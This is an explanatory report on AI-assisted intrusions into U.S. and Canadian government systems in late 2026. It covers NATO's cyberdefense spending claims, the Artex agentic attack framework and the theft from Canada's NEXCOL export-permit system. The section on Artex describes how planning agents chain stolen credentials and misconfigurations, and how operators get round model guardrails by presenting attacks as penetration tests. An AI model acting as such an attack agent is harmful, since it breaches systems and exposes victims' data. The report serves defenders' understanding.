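# AI-assisted intrusions into U.S. and Canadian systems in late 2026

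## What the NATO official said, and the terms needed to check it

In an AI-assisted intrusion, people set the goal and an AI system plans or carries out at least one stage of breaking into a computer system. Intruders broke into several government systems in the United States and Canada in late 2026, and officials or reporters linked some of these intrusions to AI. The intrusions included the theft of data from NEXCOL, Canada's online system for import and export permits, and breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the U.S. Department of Agriculture. Artex, an open-source program that uses language models to automate stages of a cyberattack, had been circulating since July.

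NATO, the military alliance to which both countries belong, entered the coverage on 2 December 2026, when Nextgov, a news site on U.S. government technology, published *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026). An hour later, its sister site Defense One ran the same story as *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026). The evidence falls well short of showing that NATO has confirmed AI attacks on two of its members and multiplied its budget in response, though the headlines may give that impression.

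### Which official, and where

The headlines and summaries of the two versions don't identify the official or the occasion. Two small details point to Dylan Browne, general manager of the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which provides NATO's shared IT. Both versions use a photograph with "BrowneNG" in its file name, and the Nextgov version has "aws", for Amazon Web Services, among its keywords. AWS was holding its re:Invent conference around then (Faye, 2026, *AWS re:Invent takeaways*), so Browne may have spoken there. But the keyword has other possible explanations. For example, the article may have mentioned in passing that AWS won approval in September to host data marked "NATO Restricted" (Kelly, 2026, *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*).

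Other outlets that week named a different person, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation. The Turkish outlet Harici reported his remarks. The Ukrainian news agency UNN relayed Harici's story in *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), and InternetUA (2026) reprinted UNN's text under the same title. According to that account, NATO's annual cyberdefense spending has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which the opening lines describe as a tenfold increase. He made the remarks as Cyber Coalition 2026, a large NATO exercise, was ending.

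The two reports probably refer to the same figure but to different officials. Two senior people in one organization could easily use the same number in the same week, but Harici may instead have taken it from Nextgov. The sentence with the dollar amounts is outside quotation marks, and InternetUA does not expressly attribute it to Ellermann-Kingombe. If Harici did take the number from Nextgov, the tenfold rise has only one source, and the second report does not confirm it.

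### What "tenfold" measures

"Tens to hundreds of millions" is a looser claim than "tenfold". It could describe a rise from $90 million to $200 million, which is little more than double, or one from $20 million to $900 million, which is a factor of 45. Whoever said "tenfold" presumably had actual totals in mind, but neither the American summaries nor the Ukrainian text includes them. Both also omit the starting year, so readers can't tell whether the budget rose tenfold over two years or fifteen.

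The amounts are far too small to be the combined cyber budgets of NATO's 32 member countries, and the Ukrainian text refers to the Alliance's own annual spending. "Tenfold" therefore probably describes what NATO spends as an organization on its own networks and staff, not what the U.S. or Canadian government spends to protect an export-permit system or a police database.

National spending is measured separately and rose much more slowly. European allies and Canada raised core defense spending by nearly 20% in 2025 over the year before, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). At their 2025 summit in The Hague, members promised to raise spending to 5% of GDP within a decade. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that 3.5% was for core defense and 1.5% for indirect spending, which includes cybersecurity. NATO expected five allies to meet the 3.5% guideline in 2026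 and seventeen to meet the 1.5% guideline. The second count is a poor measure of cyberdefense because energy resilience, supply chains and logistics also count toward the 1.5%, so a country could reach it without hiring any more network defenders.

The reports emphasize different reasons for the increase in spending. Both American headlines link it to AI with the words "as AI threats grow". In the Ukrainian account, Ellermann-Kingombe lists Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of cyber threats, and the text describes this as one of the reasons for the increase. AI may well be another, but hostile states were attacking NATO networks long before language models could help them, and nobody in these reports says how much of the new money is meant to counter AI threats in particular.

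### Whether the official spoke of the U.S. and Canadian intrusions

According to the Nextgov summary, NATO is using AI to search its own networks for flaws "as Canadian and U.S. officials confront intrusions involving the technology". The summary mentions the intrusions alongside NATO's work but does not attribute any remark about them to the NATO official. The Defense One summary states more directly that "AI was used in recent penetrations of U.S., Canadian systems", but this is the outlet's own assertion, attributed to no speaker. InternetUA's account of Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks does not mention intrusions in either country.

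More likely, the reporters added the intrusions as context, as news stories ordinarily do. A direct quotation from the official about NEXCOL or the FBI would disprove this. Without one, NATO can't be cited as a source for the use of AI in those cases, and the evidence has to come from the governments that own the systems and the people who investigated.

### The shrinking time between a flaw and an attack

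NATO's stated worry is speed. Some software flaws let an outsider do things the owner never intended. To use such a flaw, an attacker has to build a working attack on it, called an exploit. According to InternetUA, Ellermann-Kingombe said that years could once pass between finding a flaw and building an exploit, and that AI could potentially cut the gap to hours or even minutes. RT's *В НАТО оценили рост уязвимости альянса перед кибератаками* (2026) has nearly the same wording, credited to the news site Rapporteur, and adds that defenders used to have weeks or months to make repairs. RT is a Russian state outlet and an unreliable source on NATO, but its version here agrees with the one from InternetUA, a Ukrainian site.

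A little arithmetic shows why the gap matters. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. Attackers need a time $t_a$ to build a working exploit, and defenders need a time $t_d$ to repair every affected machine. The system then stands open for

$$\max(0,\; t_d - t_a).$$

Take an organization that needs 30 days for repairs. If the exploit takes a year, the system is never exposed. If it takes six hours, the exposure is 29 days and 18 hours. Cutting six hours to six minutes adds less than six hours more. Most of the damage is done well before anyone gets to "minutes", and after that point the only number worth much effort is the defenders' own repair time. (If attackers find the flaw first and keep quiet, the defenders' clock starts late and things are worse than the formula suggests.)

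Ellermann-Kingombe said "potentially", describing where things may go, and gave no measured average. The concern is shared in general terms by the leaders of the cyber agencies in Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In a joint statement on the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) website, they warn that frontier AI can make assumptions about risk outdated "in months, not years". The head of Canada's Cyber Centre is among the signers. The statement is a shared forecast by people with access to secret reporting, but it is weaker evidence about any particular break-in.

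### What NATO does with AI

None of the reports breaks the hundreds of millions down by purpose, but they do show the kind of work NATO is paying for or taking part in. The best-documented example is an arrangement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, dated 17 November, OpenAI announced that it works with NCIA to give NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. The access is through Daybreak, a program that vetted defenders use for authorized jobs such as reviewing code, looking into suspicious activity, checking whether a suspected flaw is real and testing the repair.

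NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the count includes both what the models read and what they write. AI agents may reread the same code many times, so the count measures activity, not how many flaws anyone fixed. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year if every month matched the peak. The real price could be several times higher or lower, but access to models probably explains only a modest part of a budget in the hundreds of millions. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Browne as saying that the agency was still learning about the economics as its use grew.

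The nearest thing to a test of how well such tools work is a European Union review of 27 software projects. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, conducted it using several companies' models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as real, Zorz reports. That is a low rate of false alarms, which are usually what makes automated flaw-hunting expensive. The figure doesn't account for flaws the models missed, and the review examined source code, not running systems, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026).

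NATO-linked training also covers attack. At Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn run by the alliance's cyberdefense research center, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, describes the exercise as training in offensive operations. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, adds that the operators deployed their agents there.

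Access to the models had caused tension within the alliance. Before the July summit in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how Washington decided which allies could use the most cyber-capable models. The November arrangement eased the problem for NATO's central bodies, and France, Germany and Poland also had access to Daybreak through their national agencies.

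NATO plans larger purchases. Browne told an NCIA conference in İzmir in November that NATO leaders had agreed to set up a shared "warfighting cloud" and adopt advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports that his agency was aiming for €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years. Cyberdefense can be only part of that sum, so the figure can't replace the missing budget totals.

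Spending on NATO's own networks also has limited reach because the alliance increasingly relies on civilian and commercial systems outside military control. Its annual cyberdefense conference on 18 November focused on this reliance, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026).

### Terms for reading the incident reports

An *intrusion* is unauthorized access to a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A *data breach* is an intrusion that exposes data or lets someone copy it. Agencies often learn of the two at different times. Staff may detect an intrusion and then need weeks to determine what data, if any, was taken, because the activity logs they rely on may be incomplete or altered by the intruder. An agency may therefore honestly report early on that it has "no evidence" of stolen data and later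 find that data was stolen.

*Privileged access* is control of an account that can change a system or reach most of its data. An intruder with an ordinary employee's password can see roughly what that employee could, while one with an administrator's password may be able to create accounts, switch off the logs and read everyone's files. The term describes what an intruder could reach, which may be far more than they took.

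A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare. If a fix existed and the system's owner had not installed it, the flaw was not a zero-day, even if the attack looked new. The difference affects who could have prevented the intrusion and what AI would have had to do, because attacking a published flaw is usually easier than discovering an unknown one.

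*Attribution* is a judgment of who carried out an attack, made with a stated degree of confidence. Whether the attackers used AI is a separate question. Investigators can find traces of an AI tool without knowing who ran it, or tie an attack to a foreign intelligence service without learning what software its hackers used.

Governments also keep *classified* and *unclassified* networks apart. A classified network carries information that the government believes would harm national security if released. Only people with a security clearance may use it, and its operators keep it separate from the public internet. NATO has four levels of classification, and the "NATO Restricted" data that AWS may now host is at the lowest. Unclassified networks carry email, personnel records, permit applications and most daily business, and they usually connect to the internet, which makes them much easier to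 attack. Their contents can still be very sensitive. A leaked list of an intelligence agency's employees could do great harm even if no single entry were secret. To assess a claim such as "hackers breached the CIA," readers therefore need to know which kind of network the hackers entered.

### Timeline, July to 5 December 2026

These are the main dates on NATO's side, with the release of Artex for reference.

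- July: A Chinese engineer releases Artex as open-source software.
- 7–8 July: NATO leaders meet in Ankara amid the dispute over allied access to cyber-capable AI models.
- 23 September: Kelly reports that AWS may host "NATO Restricted" data.
- 2–6 November: Participants in Crossed Swords build and test AI agents in Tallinn.
- 17 November: OpenAI announces its work with NCIA.
- 18 November: Allies and industry leaders meet at NATO headquarters for the annual cyberdefense conference.
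- 2 December: Nextgov and Defense One report the tenfold rise in spending.
- 4 December: RT relays Ellermann-Kingombe's warning about hours or minutes.
- 5 December: InternetUA reprints the account with the dollar amounts.

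## How AI attack tools such as Artex carry out an intrusion

Artex began as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company lets testers attack its systems to find weak points it can repair. Testers have long used scanners for the dull parts of this work. A scanner runs a fixed list of checks, and a person reads the results and decides what to try next. Agentic offensive frameworks use a language model to do much of the reading and deciding.

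Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) named Artex on 30 October, a month before CISA did so in an alert. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists five examples of these tools: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA and the FBI both write "super intelligence", or SI, where almost everyone else writes AI, but the term doesn't mean that the software is smarter than people. The FBI uses it because of a Trump administration executive order, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), and CISA presumably has the same reason.

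### From a stated goal to a break-in

An operator types a goal in ordinary language, such as getting into a particular company's customer records. A planning agent, which is a language model instructed to manage the job, splits the goal into tasks and assigns them to specialized agents. One agent might survey the company's internet-facing machines while another checks whether a leaked password still works. The agents can run software tools, so they act on the network directly instead of advising a human hacker. They send all their results, including error messages, to the planning agent, which issues new tasks. This cycle continues until the agents reach the goal, they run out of options or the operator stops them.

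The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes Artex as a framework whose agents turn a plain-language goal into machine commands and need little human input after that.

Unlike a scanner, a framework feeds the results of each step into the next. Suppose an agent finds a forgotten supplier portal with a weak password, and a file inside contains a second password. A scanner would report the portal and stop. In a framework, the second password goes straight to the planning agent, and other agents start trying it elsewhere. The FBI's later notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and use of newly discovered credentials as signs of this behavior. It adds that these attacks chain several minor configuration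 mistakes to gain administrative control, so no single weakness has to be serious.

Most of the time saved probably comes from the gaps between steps. If an intrusion has $n$ steps, and step $i$ takes $w_i$ of machine work followed by $d_i$ of waiting for a decision, the total time is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i + d_i).$$

An intrusion with eight 15-minute steps takes more than a week if the hacker checks each result the next morning. If a model picks each next step within a minute, the same intrusion takes a little over two hours, even though the tools run no faster. The hacker can also run it against many organizations at once. Microsoft similarly pointed out that agents keep working through nights, weekends and holidays, when many defenders are at home.

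The agents don't always succeed. In the activity the FBI recorded, they cataloged more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, but security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a network's accounts. The agents' heavy traffic may also set off alarms, but it is hard for defenders to respond before the agents have finished.

### Outside models

Artex has no model of its own. It works with whichever outside model the operator connects, much as a mail program works with different mail providers. The FBI names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the possibilities, along with DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, which it groups together as open-source or Chinese-origin. (Grok is American.)

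Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' installations covered by the FBI's alert, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI says attackers use these models because they are capable enough, fairly cheap and have no visible guardrails when the operator presents the job as penetration testing. Attackers who hide their installations well may prefer other models, but nobody can examine what they run.

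Price matters more in these attacks than in most uses of AI, because agents working on hundreds of targets make a huge number of requests and most lead nowhere. A cheap model of adequate quality can therefore be a better buy than the best one available. Amazon found that some groups avoid paying by using Artex to steal credentials for AI models and then running the next round of theft on the stolen accounts, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. These groups use whatever models the stolen accounts can reach, which may affect the mix of models that investigators see.

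The lack of guardrails reflects the difficulty of telling a penetration test from a crime. Both can consist of exactly the same steps, and they differ in whether the system's owner gave permission, which a model usually can't verify from what an operator types. Refusing all such work would leave honest testers without help, but trusting every operator's claim of permission would also help criminals.

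Because the models are interchangeable, no single AI company can disable Artex by banning its users. Banned users can switch to a competitor's model or run an open model on their own machines, where no company sees the requests. Artex also improves whenever a user connects a better model, even if its code stays the same.

### Release, abuse and withdrawal

According to the FBI, a developer using the name Autumn-27 put Artex on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026. Greig reported in November that the release was in August, and a release around the turn of the month would explain the difference. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly the same as bookmarking it.

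Criminals quickly adopted Artex. According to the FBI, malicious use began no later than August, and attackers in one early campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Until then, most attackers who used AI had asked chatbots for help. In September, Google reported that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to let agents carry out the work.

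On 8 October the developer gave up the project. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), the developer wrote that Artex was for research and for companies testing their own systems, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Artex would become closed source, with no further public versions.

By that date people had copied the code more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The FBI reports that Artex still circulates in modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO, so taking down the original did little to restrict access. Publicity about the misuse probably attracted new users.

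### What the console counts measure

An Artex console is the control page where an operator sets goals and follows the agents' work. Some operators leave their consoles reachable from the open internet, where scanning companies can count them. In *ARTEX*, published on 5 November, the scanning company Censys reported detecting 1,465 machines running exposed consoles (Lake, 2026). The FBI's alert eight days later gives a figure of over 1,600, which Greig also attributes to Censys. The difference may come from an updated scan, or from counting consoles instead of machines, since one machine can run several.

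ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), relaying a report by The Hacker News, gives a much larger count, published in December, of 8,427 exposed consoles in data collected between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew Artex.

The figure of 1,600 appears to count the consoles online at about one time, while 8,427 is a running total over almost six months and includes consoles that had since disappeared. An operator who moved to a new rented server every week might be counted many times in that total. The two figures therefore don't show that the number of consoles grew fivefold in three weeks.

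Even so, new consoles appeared much faster after the withdrawal. The 831 earlier consoles appeared over ten to fourteen weeks, depending on the date of release, or about 8 to 12 a day. After 8 October the rate was around 160 a day. Some of the increase surely came from attackers, and some from people who read about the South Korean thefts and installed Artex to study it. ThreatRoundup notes that researchers and hired testers also run consoles, and nobody has published a breakdown.

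A console is evidence that someone installed the software. It may sit idle or belong to a tester with full permission, but an attacker can also use a single console against hundreds of organizations. The FBI thinks the real number of installations is much higher than the number found because firewalls and private networks hide many of them, and careful attackers have reason to hide theirs. The number of consoles found therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of attacks.

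The Cyber Centre knows of servers running Artex that have targeted Canadian organizations for several months, but it cautions that such targeting "is not an indication of compromise".

In the Cyber Centre's worldwide analysis, Artex accounted for about 46% of the visible infrastructure for AI attack tools, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%. Cairn must fall within the remaining 12%, if it appears at all. These shares cover only servers that outsiders can find, so a tool used by a few skilled groups would barely show up in them, however much damage it did.

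### The three-hour figure

The FBI and the Cyber Centre both report that some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours. Both are very probably repeating Microsoft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, describes a group that the company tracks as Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese government. Greig, citing the report, writes that the group gained privileged access in less than three hours in multiple instances. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), published four days later, gives the same figure in its account of Storm-0940. The bulletin uses Microsoft's name for the group and mentions activities "made public this week".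 The Cyber Centre's November advisory credits Microsoft for the account of Storm-0940's use of Artex.

The FBI's alert also supports this. It uses the same footnote for the three-hour figure and for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company. That attack was a main subject of Microsoft's report.

The number that both agencies give should count as one company's observation, although either agency may have seen fast intrusions of its own. A later story, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), seems to offer a second source because it reports that Canadian officials said they "dealt with" incidents this fast. "Dealt with" is probably a loose paraphrase, since the October bulletin describes Storm-0940's campaign without saying that the Cyber Centre handled any of the cases.

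Microsoft was well placed to observe Storm-0940 because the group was breaking into Microsoft's own cloud services, where the company can see sign-ins and account changes. The figure is probably accurate for the cases it describes, but readers can easily infer more from it than it measures.

The reported time to privileged access describes only fast, successful intrusions. Microsoft says most of the group's targeting failed, and "multiple instances" out of hundreds of targets are not enough to calculate an average. After gaining privileged access, the intruder may need hours or days more to find and copy valuable data.

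Some of the speed may come from stolen credentials. In the ConnectWise attack, the intruders had credentials for a backup service that customers had already allowed into their systems. Such credentials give an intruder most of the access needed, with or without AI. Microsoft says Artex helped the intruders use them faster. Measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how long the same group took on similar targets before it had Artex. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so Microsoft may well have the records to make that comparison.

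Other numbers from the campaign are less impressive than they look. Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but simple scripts could guess passwords that fast long before language models existed. Microsoft also counted more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October, which would take less than 40 minutes at that rate. Nearly 98% of the activity met with a lockout, the response a system gives when it has frozen an account after too many wrong passwords, so almost all of this effort was wasted.

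The number of victims is also uncertain. According to the FBI's alert, the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate areas within a cloud service). A reprint of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) instead refers to "attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants. The reprint's weaker wording fits better with Microsoft's statement that most of the targeting failed, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of organizations breached.

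### Whether the techniques are new

CISA says all these frameworks change only the speed and scale of attackers' work, not their techniques or "the vulnerabilities they target". The Cyber Centre, which contributed to CISA's alert, had already written that none of Storm-0940's techniques were new.

Most of the public evidence suggests that AI attack tools exploit familiar weaknesses. Those the FBI lists for Artex include poor administrator passwords, leaked credentials and web services that don't verify who is making a request, all of which an experienced security tester would recognize. CISA also refers readers to a British government notice whose title begins "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster".

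But scale alone can turn a long shot into a likely success. If each path into a network has a probability $q$ of working, and the attacker tries $k$ of them, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 2%, a person who has time to try five paths succeeds about 10% of the time, while agents that try a hundred succeed about 87% of the time. The formula treats the paths as independent, which overstates the danger for a well-run network, where one good policy may close dozens of paths at once. Even so, an attacker can succeed far more often by trying more paths, without learning any new techniques.

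Scale also affects which systems are attacked. The FBI considers Artex especially good at finding and exploiting peripheral systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for sales staff. Human hackers often left these systems alone because their time was limited. The flaws are familiar kinds, but the systems' owners may have been relying, knowingly or not, on attackers not looking for them. CISA's claim could therefore give these owners a false sense of security even if it is true of the techniques.

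Google's findings challenge the claim more strongly. In the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, Google wrote that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that a framework had built working attacks on software flaws without human help. If those flaws were already public, CISA's statement still holds, and the finding would mainly concern the time it takes to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which worried NATO's Ellermann-Kingombe.

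Cairn is the hardest case for CISA. In late November Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had used it against several universities in Asia and may have discovered a zero-day. Greig, summarizing the report in one sentence, writes that they "allegedly" did so. Installing every update would not have protected a university against a zero-day. If an agent found one during a live intrusion, at least one framework is not limited to flaws that defenders already know about. Google has separately seen Cairn in intrusions at U.S. aerospace companies.

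This is plausible, because models have found real flaws in source code for defenders, as the European Union's review of 27 software projects showed, and attackers can use similar models. Confirming the Cairn case would require the software's maker to acknowledge the flaw and the date it was fixed, as well as records showing that the agents discovered it. A human operator could have known about the flaw already and used Cairn only to exploit it, in which case CISA's description would cover everything Cairn did.

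Attackers have used zero-days sparingly because they are hard to find. A tool that finds them easily would weaken the advice to install updates promptly, though that advice would still be good against other attacks. CISA could also reply that skilled hackers have used zero-days for decades, so even a confirmed discovery would add no new technique, but this would defend its wording and not its practical message.

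CISA is probably right about the great majority of incidents up to November 2026, since it has responded to "numerous" cases at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. A spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies were involved. CISA's claim is less reliable as a forecast, because the Cyber Centre itself expects AI-enabled attacks to become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves.

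### What people still do

Cyberattacks are "not yet fully autonomous", according to the Cyber Centre. People choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. The Cyber Centre's November advisory repeats this, citing the October bulletin, so it is not a separate assessment. ThreatRoundup describes the same division of labor.

The security company Huntress had its own data on the ConnectWise attack, which provide some independent support for Microsoft's account of an AI agent driving it. *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which Huntress considers consistent with that account. But an ordinary script run by a person might leave much the same traces, so the data are better evidence for the operator than for the AI.

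How closely people supervise the agents is less clear. The FBI describes minimal interaction after someone sets the objective, and Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, describes long-running operations "with minimal human intervention". Supervision very likely varies between groups, because spies who fear discovery have good reason to watch every step, while thieves who will take money from any bank can leave the agents running overnight.

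Attackers may also make fewer decisions about targets than they once did. Artex helped Storm-0940 identify targets, and the Cyber Centre warns that such tools let attackers choose systems because they are exposed and vulnerable. An operator could name an industry or a country and leave the agents to find and break into its least secure organizations, including ones the operator had never heard of.

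## The theft from Canada's export-permit system and Ottawa's response

Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, learned on 25 November 2026 that intruders had broken into NEXCOL, the website where companies apply for permits to export weapons and other controlled goods. Within a week, ministers confirmed that data had been stolen and said about 125,000 documents were affected. They also said that attackers using AI tools appeared to be behind several weeks of unauthorized activity on government networks. This does not necessarily mean that the people who broke into NEXCOL used AI.

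### From discovery to disclosure

Most of the dates come from Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), which the minister, Anita Anand, issued on 30 November. Anand said the department "became aware" of the breach on 25 November, which does not establish when the intruders got in. *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, dates the breach to 25 November, but this is probably a loose paraphrase.

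Officials discovered the breach of NEXCOL while investigating unauthorized activity that the government had been detecting on its networks for several weeks, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026). The intruders may have had access to NEXCOL for most of that period or for only a few hours. Palliser Post's *Anand* (2026) reports that attackers "had been inside its networks for weeks", but the Chief Information Officer's statement would also fit a series of short intrusions.

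Global Affairs Canada took NEXCOL offline, added protective measures, tested the system and restored all services on Saturday 28 November. The quick return suggests the department believed it had found and closed the entry point, though Anand did not describe the entry point or the repair.

Claims Journal's *Carney Warns AI Security Risk Will Grow After Canada Cyberattack* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports an interview that Energy Minister Tim Hodgson gave on 27 November, before the public knew of the breach. Asked about the rise in hacking, Hodgson said AI was making such threats "more challenging and potentially more dangerous" and called defense "an ongoing game of cat and mouse". He was talking about critical infrastructure in general, so his remarks aren't evidence about NEXCOL.

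The government went public on the evening of Monday 30 November with two statements. In one, the Chief Information Officer, who speaks for the whole government during cyber incidents, disclosed the weeks of unauthorized activity. The Brandon Sun's *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026) pointed out that this statement did not identify the affected systems or say whether any data had been breached. In the other, Anand named NEXCOL and said that officials had been instructed that day to contact the affected users.

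By then five days had passed since the discovery. Investigators need time to work out whose files an intruder reached, and an early announcement can warn intruders who are still active in other systems. But exporters could have used those days to watch for fraud and tell their customers. Anand's statement gave no reason for the delay.

On the morning of Tuesday 1 December, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that "some data" had been compromised, without saying what it was or how many people it concerned, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026). The defense minister went further and said that data had been stolen, the AP reported in SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). That evening, Anand posted an update with the first figures: about 4,600 individuals or organizations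 and about 125,000 documents.

Xinhua and Prokerala's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026) both attribute these figures to the department and date them to Wednesday. The sentences Prokerala quotes are the same as Anand's from Tuesday, so the Wednesday figures repeat the same count and do not independently confirm the total.

### What NEXCOL is for

Canada requires permits to export weapons and many civilian goods with military uses, such as certain sensors, machine tools and software. Companies also use NEXCOL for arms import permits and related certificates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News. The department received 5,724 export permit applications in 2025.

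Officials have not described the contents of the 125,000 documents. A permit application normally names the seller and the foreign buyer and lists the goods, their quantity and their value. Officials may also ask for technical specifications, contracts and a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. The affected documents could include any of these, but that is an inference from how export licensing works.

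NEXCOL is a web-based system open to private companies, so it is very probably unclassified. Its contents could still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because permit files show what a country's defense industry sells and to whom. An analyst could use several years of spare-parts orders to estimate how many of a certain vehicle another army keeps running. Technical attachments might help an engineer copy a product or find its weak points. Refused applications show which goods Canadian officials consider too sensitive for which buyers. A state under sanctions could use that knowledge to set up a front company whose applications look more like successful ones.

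Criminals would have simpler uses for the files. Someone who knows what a company is about to ship, and to whom, can send the customer a convincing invoice with a false bank account number. A thief could also threaten to publish prices and contracts unless the company pays. If the files include applications to import firearms, they may contain the names and addresses of gun dealers or collectors. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) had warned in June that attackers were already using AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages, and details from real permit files would make such messages more convincing still.

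Anand said in a Bloomberg Television interview on 1 December that the breach was "very concerning for not just suppliers" applying for permits but for government systems "across the board". Officials were still trying to identify the attacker, and the choice of target was little help because both spies and thieves would want the files.

### What the two figures measure

Anand said the documents had been "affected", which might mean that the intruders copied them, opened them or only had access to them. The defense minister confirmed a theft, but the intruders may not have taken all 125,000 documents. The published total is better evidence of how many they could reach than of how many they took.

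The breach probably reached files from several years. The 125,000 documents average about 27 for each of the 4,600 affected parties. If they all came from the 5,724 applications of 2025, each application would have about 22 documents, which is a lot of paperwork for a routine permit. If an application contains five documents on average, the total represents 25,000 applications, or more than four years' worth at the 2025 rate. However, import permits and certificates, which the 5,724 doesn't include, could account for some of the documents.

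On a system like this, an exporter's login would ordinarily open only that exporter's files. To reach the files of thousands of parties, the intruders must have had privileged access, used a very large number of stolen logins, or exploited a flaw that gave them access to other accounts' files. Officials did not say which of these happened.

The 4,600 may not include everyone affected. Anand's first statement referred to contacting "impacted users", while the later update referred to "individuals or organizations" affected through the breach. Foreign buyers named in Canadian companies' applications never had NEXCOL accounts, and it is unclear whether the count includes them. The phrase "at this point" in the update also leaves room for the total to change.

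*More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026) reports that the department had directly contacted all of the affected people and organizations by Tuesday evening. Anand had given the instruction the day before. The Chief Information Officer had promised in general terms that the responsible department would notify people once the government determined that an incident had affected their information. If investigators find that other systems lost data, more notices should follow.

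### What officials said about AI

Some of the published remarks about AI concern the activity on government networks, while others concern attackers in general or the future.

| Speaker and date | What the remark was about | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer, 30 November (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Several weeks of unauthorized activity on government networks | The activity "appears to be the result of" attackers using "AI-enabled tools" |
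| Chief Information Officer, 30 November (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Attackers in general | AI helps them find and use known weaknesses more quickly |
| Anand, 30 November (Global Affairs Canada) | The activity whose detection led to the NEXCOL breach | The same wording as the Chief Information Officer's |
| Carney, 1 December (ABC News) | Future threats to national security | They will increase "because of the developments in AI" |
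| Global Affairs Canada's update, 1–2 December (Xinhua) | Future cyberattacks | AI and other new technologies are likely to make them more widespread |

None of these remarks is specifically about how the intruders got into NEXCOL. Anand's comes closest, but it applies the phrase about AI-enabled tools to the unauthorized activity on government networks, which officials detected before they uncovered the NEXCOL breach. The same attackers probably did both, since the minister would otherwise have had little reason to mention the tools. But officials who search their networks hard for one intruder sometimes find another, and that could have happened with NEXCOL.

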